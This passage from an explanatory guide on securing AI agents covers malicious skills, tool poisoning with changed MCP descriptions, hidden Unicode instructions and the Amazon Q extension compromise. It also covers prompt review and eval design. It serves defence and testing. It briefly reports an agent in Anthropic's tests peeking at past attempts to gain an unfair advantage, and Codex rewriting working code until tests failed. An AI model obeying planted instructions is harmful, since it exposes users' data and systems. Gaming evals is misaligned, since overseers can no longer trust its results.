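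## What are the risks of installing instructions written by others?

The harmful text at Anthropic, at xAI and in MJ Rathbun's files came from an operator, an employee or the agent itself. An outsider can also get instructions into an agent by publishing something that operators choose to install. The kitchenware shop's owner installed instructions written by others when she added a skill for apology e-mails and connected her supplier's refund tool.

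An agent treats a skill, a shared context file or a tool description as guidance, and acts on it with whatever access the operator has given the agent. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the operator has told the harness always to allow a certain command, a skill can have the agent run that command without anyone approving it again. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". It cites a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill described as making animated images that could silently download and run ransomware.

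Prompt injection usually reaches an agent through a web page, e-mail or other document that it reads during a task, rather than through a skill the operator chose to install. Developers train models to treat commands in such documents as information. That training helps less against a harmful skill, because skills are useful only if the model follows them. But a skill's text stays in place, so an operator can inspect it in advance. For this reason, *SkillGate* (2026) recommends screening skills before installation.

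The two risks can also combine. Gandhi and colleagues describe skills that tell an agent to run commands it finds on a web page. Such a skill's author may mean no harm, but anyone who can edit the page controls what the agent runs.

### Text that a reader cannot see

Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent text, includes invisible characters. A text editor may not show them, but the model still receives them. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how researchers at Pillar Security used such characters to hide instructions in rules files, which these two coding assistants load as context. The hidden instructions could make an assistant add malicious code to the software it was writing, while the rules file looked harmless to a person checking it.

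This was a demonstration, and hidden text seems to play a small part in real attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found 632 harmful features in 157 malicious skills, but only 16 of those features were instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. Software can also find invisible characters easily, because it checks character codes rather than what appears on the screen.

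Readers can miss visible text too. One of the 157 skills was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines were instructions to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

### Tool descriptions that stay hidden or change

In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described "tool poisoning", in which someone puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. Willison noted that the model can see these instructions but the user normally can't. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), harnesses by default ask the user to confirm each tool call and show the tool's name, inputs and result. That information doesn't include the description that may have led to the call, and many users can switch the confirmation off.

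A description can also change after approval, because the harness fetches the latest version when it restarts. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool that offered a fact of the day. According to PolicyLayer, a security vendor, the tool's description was harmless when the user first launched the program, but on the second launch the server sent a new one with instructions to forward the user's chat history to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. The researchers tested the attack on Cursor, but it could work on any harness that saves an approval and doesn't check for changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients do not alert users to such changes.

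It is unclear how often this happens outside demonstrations. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists 47 findings of tool poisoning in an audit of 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026. A finding doesn't show that an attacker used the server against anyone.

### How many public skills are harmful?

In February 2026, attackers used ClawHub, one of the large public collections where people search for skills, to distribute fake productivity skills that stole passwords and keys from users of the OpenClaw agent. *SkillGate* cites a count of 1,184 malicious packages, roughly 20% of the skills listed.

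Researchers have since tried to measure the problem more broadly. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined two marketplaces, and Liu, Chen and colleagues later took a larger sample from the same two. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) covers ClawHub. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected skills from GitHub and three marketplaces, including ClawHub.

| Study | Skills collected or analysed | What the researchers counted | Result |
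|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Skills with at least one risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Skills confirmed as malicious | 157 (0.16%) |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | Skills confirmed as malicious | 627 (0.95%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | Flagged cases still suspicious after a check of the surrounding project | 15 of 2,887 (0.52%) |

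The highest figure includes careless mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues built SkillScan, a scanner that used fixed rules and a language model's judgement to detect 14 patterns, such as sending data to an outside address or installing other software without specifying a version. To check its accuracy, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results. SkillScan found 52 of the 63 skills they had labelled vulnerable and wrongly flagged 8 others. But it couldn't distinguish a deliberate attack from an honest mistake, or from a legitimate tool that needs risky abilities. For example, it flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in a smaller sample.

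Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for evidence of malicious intent. Their pattern search found 4,287 candidate skills, which they ran in isolated environments containing fake passwords and keys. They monitored what each skill did, including whether it sent the fake credentials elsewhere. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that triggered a warning and confirmed 157 as malicious. The marketplaces later removed all 157.

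The true number is probably higher, since each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At the same rate, all 4,130 would include about 80 missed attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that the test hadn't triggered, so the researchers couldn't tell from the runs what it would do.

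The ClawHub study also combined runtime tests with manual review. A few publishers were responsible for most of the 627 malicious skills. Only 23 of those skills were still identifiable in the registry by mid-July 2026, so a rate of malicious skills measured in one month can be out of date by the next.

Holzbauer and colleagues started with the marketplaces' warnings, which flagged between 6% and 46.8% of skills, depending on the marketplace. They checked whether a flagged skill's behaviour made sense given the surrounding code and documentation. Their 0.52% is a share of the flagged cases they examined, so it doesn't mean that one in 200 public skills is malicious.

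A good project history can also mislead users. The same researchers found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over and so control 121 skills listed in marketplaces. Users had installed one of those skills more than 1,000 times.

These results suggest that a randomly chosen skill is unlikely to be malicious. But operators don't choose at random, and attackers try to influence the choice. A single attacker made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and each of the 85 imitated a different brand.

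Carelessly written skills may be a more common problem than malicious ones for an operator who sticks to well-known sources. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories containing skills. Three analysts confirmed 53 of the scanner's 59 findings, spread over 23 repositories. The problems included instructions that bypassed approvals, disclosed credentials or let outside content control what the agent ran. The researchers rated ten as medium or high severity and reported them to the maintainers. A well-meaning author can fix a flawed skill, but a marketplace needs to remove a malicious one. Either kind could leak the kitchenware shop's customer records.

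### The change to Amazon's Q Developer extension

In July 2025, someone inserted malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the change to 13 July and reports that the extension had nearly a million installs.

An access token in Amazon's automated build system had broader permissions than it should have, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

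The added text was a prompt for the coding agent. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), its aim was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An operator who installed the update would have had no particular reason to suspect it, because it came from Amazon through the usual channel.

The attack failed because of a syntax error. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the added code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, but the error made the call fail. AWS found that the code had not changed any services or customer environments. The failed attack doesn't show how much damage a working version would have done. The model might have refused to delete everything, and some users' permissions might have blocked the deletion.

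AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to delete any copies of 1.84.0, including modified ones. The harmful text had reached customers through an automatic release, but the bulletin doesn't mention a new requirement for someone to review changes before release.

### Showing the text and fixing the version

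The simplest defence is to show the operator the full text before installation, with invisible characters marked. This would expose a hidden instruction in a rules file and the supplier's sentence about dissatisfied customers. It would work less well for long skills. The skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues studied averaged 287 lines. Their two expert reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill they labelled and still initially disagreed about 34 of the 200. No published study appears to have tested how many harmful skills ordinary operators would reject after seeing the full text.

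Operators also can't assume that someone else has read a skill. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that 77.86% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 had no stars and no comments. People may have read those skills without leaving either, but a newcomer can't tell whether anyone has.

An operator who has checked a text can record its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash, so the harness can reject any version that doesn't match. This check would have stopped Invariant's altered tool description, and it would prevent an attacker who took over an abandoned repository from changing a skill the operator had already approved.

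A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed. Amazon Q 1.84.0 was malicious, but it would have passed a check against its own recorded hash. The check also doesn't cover anything a skill downloads later. Downloading and running outside code was the most common harmful feature in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, accounting for 159 of the 632 instances. The owner of a remote tool can also change what it does without changing its description.

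### Asking again after a change

If the text has changed, the harness can show the operator the changes and ask for approval again. But harmless changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. An operator with 20 typical tools would have six or seven modified ones to check over that period. People who see many requests may start approving them automatically.

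*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked an MCP registry for 89 days and found that checking only the tools that had changed before, which would save time, missed too many changes in other tools. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text reviewed and regularly checking every tool.

Users can approve more than they realise, even when the request for approval is clear. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in software used by the Q Developer plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically.

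### What scanners miss

A scanner could reduce how much text an operator has to read, but test results vary widely. Xiong and Zhang tested the three scanners used on ClawHub. Two people with software security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and the researchers used those labels to estimate error rates for a pool of 276 skills. Gandhi and colleagues compared their own scanner with others, including SkillSieve, on 556 labelled cases. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) cites figures that the security company Snyk reported for its own product.

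In the table, a miss is a skill that the scanner should have flagged but didn't, and a false alarm is an acceptable skill that it flagged.

| Scanner | Tester | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's language-model scanner | Xiong and Zhang | 39% | 19% |
| ClawHub's rule-based scanner | Xiong and Zhang | 78% | 5% |
| VirusTotal, which combines results from many security products | Xiong and Zhang | 75% | 15% |
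| SkillScan | Its developers | 17% | 6% |
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | Its developers | 4% | 4% |
| SkillSieve | Gandhi and colleagues | 45% | 0.6% |
| Snyk's scanner | Snyk | 0–10% | 0% of 100 skills |

Developers reported the best results for their own scanners. Part of the gap may come from the test material, because the benchmark Gandhi and colleagues used consists mainly of deliberately malicious skills. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged anything that deserved a person's attention, including carelessness, so their results don't show that VirusTotal misses 75% of malicious skills. But the reviewers also found a concern in about 24% of the skills that none of ClawHub's scanners had flagged, so a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

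Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, close to the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. A scanner with a 4.1% miss rate and a 4.2% false-alarm rate would catch about 153 of them and wrongly flag about 4,200 harmless ones. Only about one warning in 28 would be correct. Many false alarms have ordinary explanations. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for research, reports that some rules flagged a skill for reading its own access key and contacting its own service, which it has to do to work.

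Scanning still finds real attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those, 262 were in three registries that already had security checks. A scanner is therefore useful for choosing which skills a person should review, but a registry's approval is not enough reason to skip that review.

Most scanners also examine one skill at a time, although two skills that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. In their GitHub sample, Gandhi and colleagues found one skill that retrieved past conversations and another that could send messages through Slack. If an agent had both skills, an attacker who controlled text it read could try to make it leak the conversations through Slack.

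### Limiting what the agent can do

Narrow permissions reduce the damage when reading and scanning miss a harmful skill. If the shop's agent can't open customer records while drafting an apology, a malicious apology skill can't make the agent leak them. The operator has to set these limits in the harness or the connected service. Gandhi and colleagues warn that a skill's own list of tools doesn't necessarily restrict which tools it can use.

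The same researchers tested changed settings, corrected skills and safer replacements as fixes. For 47 of 55 findings, the fixes blocked a demonstration attack in all three trials while the skill still did its normal task. Fixes for six others were only partly effective, and the researchers couldn't test the remaining two. Each trial repeated a known attack, so the results don't show how well the fixes would stop a new one.

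Permissions are less useful when the harmful action is also part of the agent's job. Blocking the refund tool, for example, would stop the agent from paying legitimate refunds. An enforced $50 limit would reduce the damage from the supplier's sentence about dissatisfied customers, but the agent could still give refunds too freely below that amount. A scanner probably wouldn't flag the sentence either, since it contains no suspicious code and calls for the tool's normal use.

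The owner may not need to install a package for a simple skill. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' sample, 88.5% of skills contained only instructions and no scripts. She could read the apology skill and copy only the useful parts into her own context file. The publisher could then no longer change what her agent receives.

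## How can a prompt be reviewed before it is used?

Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop has copied the useful part of the apology skill into her context file and removed the skill. The model still receives more than that file, so she needs a copy of the assembled prompt before she can review what the agent will act on.

### Capturing the assembled prompt

She can get one by using a proxy like Husain's to log the requests that the harness sends to the model provider. Trial conversations with invented customers keep real personal data out of the log. She needs several, because some text arrives only after the opening prompt. One conversation should use every tool, one should run long enough to trigger compaction, and one should make the agent hand work to a subagent.

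The log also contains the text that the harness adds around the operator's own. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the introduction that Claude Code puts before a project's CLAUDE.md file. It includes the sentence "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." A developer who wrote a loose preference in that file would learn from the log that the model receives it as a strict order. Codex puts no such sentence before an AGENTS.md file.

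A vendor's published prompt may be much shorter than the one the model receives. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders. For five Claude models, it compared Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text concerned tools. Nobody has verified the leaked versions, but on average they contained about three quarters of the published wording, so they are unlikely to be entirely invented.

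The owner doesn't need to log the prompt every day, since the vendor's part of it barely changed within a version in the sessions Mason recorded. She can log it again after each update and check her context and memory files separately. The log still won't include anything the provider adds on its own servers.

### Comparing the parts of a prompt

With the full text in hand, a reviewer can look for passages that work against each other. Mason did this for Claude Code's prompt in the Arbiter study of March 2026, in three steps:

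1. Split: Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each one by hand. The labels record what the block is about and whether it requires something, forbids something, advises or informs.
2. Set rules: Five rules define what counts as a problem. One passage may require what another forbids, two may cover the same ground in different words, or two may be exact copies. It may be unclear which of two instructions takes priority, or one passage may depend on another without mentioning it.
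3. Filter and compare: Checking every block against every block under five rules would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks. Mason kept only pairs with related subjects and relevant types of instruction, which left 100 to 200. Ordinary code handled exact copies and unclear priorities, and a language model helped with the rest.

The figure of 15,680 counts each pair of blocks twice and includes each block paired with itself. Checking only the 1,540 distinct pairs would take 7,700 checks, which is still far too many for a person.

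Mason found 21 problems:

| Kind | Number | Example from Claude Code's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do list tool; never use it when saving a set of changes |
| Overlap | 13 | Read a file before editing it, stated in three places in slightly different words |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Run tool calls in parallel; follow the steps for saving changes in order |
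| Hidden dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the file-editing tools; a general rule forbids using the command line instead |

All four contradictions concern the to-do list tool. Two passages told the model to use it, and two others banned it, one for saving changes and one for submitting them to colleagues, which makes four conflicting pairs. One clearly worded exception would resolve them all. Mason rated 14 of the 21 problems as minor. Most of the overlaps do no harm as long as the copies agree, but anyone who later edits one copy and misses the others will create a contradiction.

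Mason judged that a program could find 20 of the 21 problems by comparing the labels on the blocks, without using a language model. In the paper's main text, the exception is the plan mode problem, but in the full list it is a clash between keeping answers short and using the to-do list tool.

The figure of 20 also makes automatic checking look easier than it is, because a person had already done the difficult work of labelling the blocks. Mason derived the rules from an earlier reading of the same prompt, so they suit its faults particularly well. No second person labelled the blocks, and Mason had no independent list of faults to compare with the results. The study therefore can't show how many problems the method missed or how well it would work on another vendor's prompt.

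### Asking models for anything interesting

Rules can only find the kinds of problem somebody has thought of, so Mason also gave the prompts to language models with a deliberately vague request to read carefully and note anything interesting. Ten models read Claude Code's prompt one after another, two read Codex's and three read Gemini CLI's. Each model after the first received the earlier findings, an instruction not to repeat them, and a list of unexplored areas. It also voted on whether another model should follow.

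The models reported 152 findings, 116 of them about Claude Code. Some concerned problems that none of the five rules covered, such as an agent that could start more agents with no stated limit. The models rated 41 findings as "curious" and 14 as "alarming".

The computing cost was $0.27, not counting people's time or one model that Mason ran through a subscription. At five minutes per finding, a person would need more than 12 hours to check all 152.

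No such check is on record. In October 2026, after an outside review and an audit of the stored data, Mason corrected several claims in the original paper:

- The paper had claimed that a human reviewed every finding. Mason had read them but had not recorded a verdict on each one, so nobody knows how many of the 152 are real faults.
- It had also claimed that the models confirmed one another's findings. They could not have done so, because Mason had told them not to repeat earlier ones.
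- It had concluded that different models notice different kinds of problem. The instruction not to repeat findings could have produced the same pattern with a single model run ten times, and Mason had not tried that.
- It had described the search as ending after three votes in a row to stop. That was true only for Claude Code. For Codex and Gemini CLI, Mason stopped at the first such vote.

The last correction matters because the first vote to stop the Claude Code search came too early. Two more models added 22 findings after it, so the searches of the other two prompts may have ended too soon.

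The best-documented finding concerns Gemini CLI, which has a tool for saving users' lasting preferences. During compaction, a separate prompt tells the model to fill in a fixed template, which then serves as "the agent's only memory". The template has no field for saved preferences, so Mason concluded that compaction would always delete them. The tool and the prompt each look correct when read alone, so a reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing them.

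Mason presents a Google bug report as independent confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than that because it describes a different compression fault, an endless loop. Google's January 2026 fix for the loop didn't add the missing field. Mason also analysed only text and didn't run the tool to see whether a saved preference disappeared. Preferences would survive if the harness stores them elsewhere and adds them to every call.

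Mason's study did not measure whether any of the faults it found changes what an agent does. A contradiction about a to-do list may have no noticeable effect, while one misleading sentence about payments could be expensive.

### How accurate are automatic checkers?

Contradictions are only one kind of fault. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, sort defects into six groups:

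- intent, such as ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting instructions
- content, such as false statements or malicious input
- structure, such as missing separators between instructions and data
- context, such as instructions lost when a conversation grows too long
- efficiency, such as needless length
- maintenance, such as changes that nobody tests

The taxonomy is a useful reminder of what to look for. Tian and colleagues built it from research papers and vendors' guidelines, so it doesn't show which defects are common or which do the most damage.

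Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) tested a checker more directly in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*. They collected context files from 100 popular code projects and looked for six common weaknesses. They used simple counts to find two of these, files of 200 lines or more and files that had not been changed since they were created. For the other four, they used a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and one researcher checked everything it flagged.

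| Weakness | Flagged by the model | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Style rules that other software already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Specialised instructions that belong in a skill | 35 | 29 |
| References to other documents without an explanation | 16 | 14 |
| Conflicting instructions | 28 | 16 |

The checker was least reliable for conflicts, which are probably the most important of the four. Still, dismissing 12 false alarms to find 16 real conflicts takes much less reading than searching the files by hand. In one real conflict, two sections of a file gave the agent different folders for new components. About four in five of the files with confirmed conflicts had at least 200 lines, compared with fewer than half of all files, so long files are a sensible place to start.

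The test doesn't show how many conflicts the model missed, because the researcher checked only the passages it had flagged. The study by He and colleagues could measure misses because they had inserted the conflicts themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts between constraints of the same type, such as two different lengths, but 74.6% on conflicts between different types, such as a required phrase and a required tone. The requests averaged only 139 words. Real prompts can be a hundred times longer, and their conflicts are often between different types of constraint, such as a spending limit and a sentence about customer satisfaction.

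The main difficulty in finding conflicts in a long document may be pairing the right passages. *Policy Central* (2026), a study of a system that looks for conflicts in police policies, found that current models label a pair of rules well when they receive it, and that most missed conflicts are in pairs the models never receive. In one scan, the system judged 4,807 pairs for $12.86. At that price, a model could judge all 1,540 pairs of blocks in Claude Code's prompt for about $4, so an operator could skip Mason's filter. But more comparisons produce more false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the pairs, a person would have to dismiss about 77.

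Checkers that look for particular words and sentence patterns are cheaper but worse at picking out real problems. Patsakis and colleagues ran one called PromptLint on all 407 of their prompts. It flagged long sentences in 95% of them, too many to help a reviewer decide where to look. Its rule for detecting passwords and keys flagged four prompts, all false alarms. The researchers' own search found 286 prompts that asked for both brevity and thoroughness, but they caution that this doesn't prove a contradiction. A prompt may reasonably ask for short chat replies and thorough reports.

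Better checkers may be possible. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes programs that would flag missing placeholders, contradictory sections and vague rules about when to involve a person. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't report how well such programs work.

### Statements that are no longer true

A prompt can be consistent and still contain a false statement, such as Anthropic's statement that its test environment had no internet access. A reviewer who compares blocks won't find such an error unless another block contradicts it.

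Xu and Wu tested what coding agents do when a context file is out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another. In one project, for example, the file specified a print command for reporting messages, although all the existing code used a logging system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project twice. Their new code followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices.

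Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them. These runs provide the behavioural evidence that Mason's study lacks, although they concern outdated statements rather than contradictions within a prompt.

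Outdated files are common. According to Xu and Wu, *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) checked 356 public projects and found that the context files in 23% of them referred to code that no longer existed. An error can also appear soon after a change. When the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to a new version of React, a library for building web pages, one of its skill files kept describing the old version for 13 days. Dates, web addresses and model names are especially likely to go out of date. Patsakis and colleagues found 15 different model names in one leaked Claude prompt.

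In an experiment, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when the code and the documentation disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. The share of the agent's choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the project tests passed.

That instruction could backfire elsewhere, because the researchers had made the file the outdated source in every project. A team might write a new rule because its old code is unsafe, and an agent following the instruction would keep copying the unsafe code. The reporting half of the sentence is less risky because it leaves a person to decide which source is right.

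### What a prompt leaves out

A reviewer also has to notice what the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They put different selections of these requirements in the prompt and measured how often the replies met each one, whether or not the prompt mentioned it.

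Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which replies met it by 22.6% on average. Still, for 41.1% of the unstated requirements, at least 98% of replies complied. This was true of 70.7% of format requirements but only 22.9% of those that applied only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Many of the shop's rules are also conditional, depending on the price, the delivery date or the state of the goods.

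A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after an update. When a developer released a new version of a model, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 14% less likely to mention customer support details in product descriptions. An operator who had never asked for those details would probably not have checked for them.

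Stating every requirement can also cause problems, because models may follow each one less reliably when the list is long. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0%. Yang and colleagues got better results by stating only the requirements that made a difference, which improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. They used older models, and newer ones may be better at guessing unstated requirements or following longer lists. But an operator still has to choose which requirements to state, and the developers whose prompts they collected had chosen poorly, since the models would have met 65.2% of those developers' requirements without being asked.

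*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) offers four tests for finding gaps in a policy, one clause at a time. Applied to the shop's $50 limit, they raise practical questions:

- Scope: Does the limit cover store credit and replacements, or only money?
- Boundary: Does the $50 include postage?
- Composition: If a $30 pan comes back after the return deadline, does the limit or the deadline decide?
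- Assumption: Who approves a large refund on a Sunday night?

### Reviewing the refund agent's prompt

The shop's prompt is short enough for the owner to compare its parts by hand. Five parts exist before a customer writes: the vendor's built-in prompt, the tool descriptions, the system prompt, the context file and the memory file. That makes ten pairs to compare, or six if she compares only the four parts that mention refunds. Suppose the returns policy in her context file accepts unused goods within 30 days.

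| Parts compared | What the owner finds |
|---|---|
| Tool descriptions and system prompt | A contradiction above $50. The system prompt also relies on the agent being able to ask staff, but no tool lets it contact them |
| Tool descriptions and returns policy | A contradiction for used goods and late returns |
| System prompt and returns policy | Unclear priority for a late return worth less than $50 |
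| Memory file and system prompt | No formal contradiction, but the note favours a full refund |
| Memory file and returns policy | The same |
| Memory file and tool descriptions | Overlap, since both favour a refund |

The memory note shows a weakness of Mason's rule for contradictions. A program that compares requirements with prohibitions would miss "Customers who mention bad reviews calm down after a full refund" because the sentence doesn't require or forbid anything. A person can see that it makes the agent more likely to give refunds.

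Filtering by subject can also hide a problem. Suppose the vendor's prompt tells the agent to complete each request without involving a person whenever possible. The owner's filter removes that sentence because it never mentions refunds, but the sentence discourages the agent from asking staff about the $80 kettle. Mason found a similar tension between acting independently and asking first in all three vendors' prompts. There are only ten pairs, so the owner should compare them all.

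### Questions for a reviewer

The evidence suggests a short list of questions. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers who use such a list find more faults.

1. Is this the complete text the model receives, including anything added later by tools, compaction or subagents?
2. Can two instructions apply to the same case and require different actions? If so, which one should win, and does the prompt make that clear?
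3. Does the agent have the tools and permissions it needs to follow each instruction?
4. Is each factual claim true of the live system? Who checked it, how, and what change would make it false?
5. What should the agent do in likely cases that the prompt doesn't mention, especially when a condition isn't met or it can't finish the task?
6. Which sentences merely inform or encourage the agent but could still push it towards an action the operator doesn't want?
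7. Which instructions could the operator remove because software already enforces them or the model follows them anyway?

The fourth question usually requires a test as well as a reading. If the prompt states that the refund tool is in test mode, the owner should issue a small refund to her own card and see whether the money arrives. The seventh question also requires a test, because a reviewer can't tell from the text alone which instructions ask for things a model would do anyway.

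### People and models as reviewers

None of the studies described here compares human and model reviewers on the same long prompt, so the choice between them has to be based on indirect evidence. Models are much faster and cheaper, and they don't get tired partway through a 13,000-word text. But they can report problems that don't exist, and several models may miss the same real problem.

A second model is also a weak check on the first. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checklist that GPT-5.4 wrote from an airline's policy and a language model then reviewed. The researchers compared all 48 items with the policy by hand and found that the checklist allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. They had expected such errors because one model's agreement with another is not independent validation.

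Asking a model to review a prompt for conflicts as a separate job may matter more than which model does the review. In tests by He and colleagues, models that rarely mentioned conflicts during a task could usually find them when asked directly. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported the conflict in almost every run while it was doing the task. These results suggest that Mason goes too far in arguing that "the agent that resolves the conflict cannot be the agent that detects it", because the judgement that lets a model work around a contradiction also keeps it from seeing one.

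Human reviewers can find out what the operator wants, and they can check facts outside the text by calling the supplier or trying the refund tool. A model with suitable access could do some of this, but a model that tests a payment system itself needs supervision.

A sensible review uses ordinary code to find exact copies, invisible characters and references to missing files. A model can then list possible conflicts and gaps, quoting the exact lines so that a person can check each one quickly. The person decides which are real, settles what the operator wants and confirms the factual claims. For a prompt as short as the shop's, the owner can read everything herself and use a model as a second check.

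She can also test her reviewers by planting ten faults in a copy of the prompt and counting how many a model or an employee finds. The faults could include a wrong return deadline and a rule that contradicts the $50 limit. The count would let her estimate how many faults reviewers miss, which neither Mason nor dos Santos and colleagues could do.

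## How is a prompt change tested, and why do tests miss harm?

The shop's owner has read her prompt and found that the supplier's sentence about dissatisfied customers contradicts her $50 limit. She can't edit the tool description, so she drafts a new line for her system prompt: "The $50 limit applies whatever a tool description says." She also gives the agent a way to contact staff. She still doesn't know whether the line works or makes the agent worse at something else. To find out, she can test both the old prompt and the new one with an eval, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

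### A prompt eval from start to finish

1. Collect failures: The owner searches complaints, staff notes and chat logs for refunds that went wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for product teams, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent often have large effects, so a small set can show them.
2. Write tasks: Each task contains a customer's messages, an order record and the correct outcome. Two people who know the shop's policy should reach the same verdict independently. The owner includes small refunds as well as large ones. Otherwise, an agent could get full marks by sending every customer to staff.
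3. Choose a scoring rule: She scores the outcome, such as whether the agent paid more than $50 without approval. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated.
4. Run both versions: She runs every task several times with each prompt, using the same model and harness as the live shop. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the order records. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the history of earlier attempts.
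5. Compare: She compares the versions task by task and reads the transcripts where the result changed.
6. Decide: She applies a rule that she set in advance. Unapproved refunds must fall, and no other score may drop by more than five points.

Suppose she has 20 tasks with large refunds and 20 with small ones, and runs each task five times per prompt. The results in the table are invented.

| Refund requested | Correct with old prompt | Correct with new prompt |
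|---|---|---|
| Above $50 | 84 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| $50 or less | 96 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| All requests | 180 of 200 | 185 of 200 |

The new line prevents 13 unapproved payments, but the agent now also sends eight more small refunds to staff, so the owner's rule requires her to reword the line. If she had looked only at the total score, which rose from 90% to 92.5%, she would have released it. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a similar problem for developers of coding agents, who see an overall score move by a few points and don't know why. It recommends evals of specific behaviours.

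An average can also hide inconsistency. An agent that handles a request correctly 75% of the time will do so three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

### Code checks and model graders

A code check is a short program that tests a definite condition, such as whether the payment record shows a refund above $50 without approval. A model grader is a language model that reads the transcript and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent explained its decision clearly. Anthropic's sample eval for a refund agent uses code to check that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and a model to grade the agent's empathy and explanation.

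Code checks cost little to run and give the same result every time, but they can reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a check that rejected 96.12 because it required 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

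Model graders can handle varied wording, but their verdicts may differ between runs. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, giving each model grader a single criterion, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. It also recommends comparing model graders' verdicts with those of human experts.

### Do graders agree with people?

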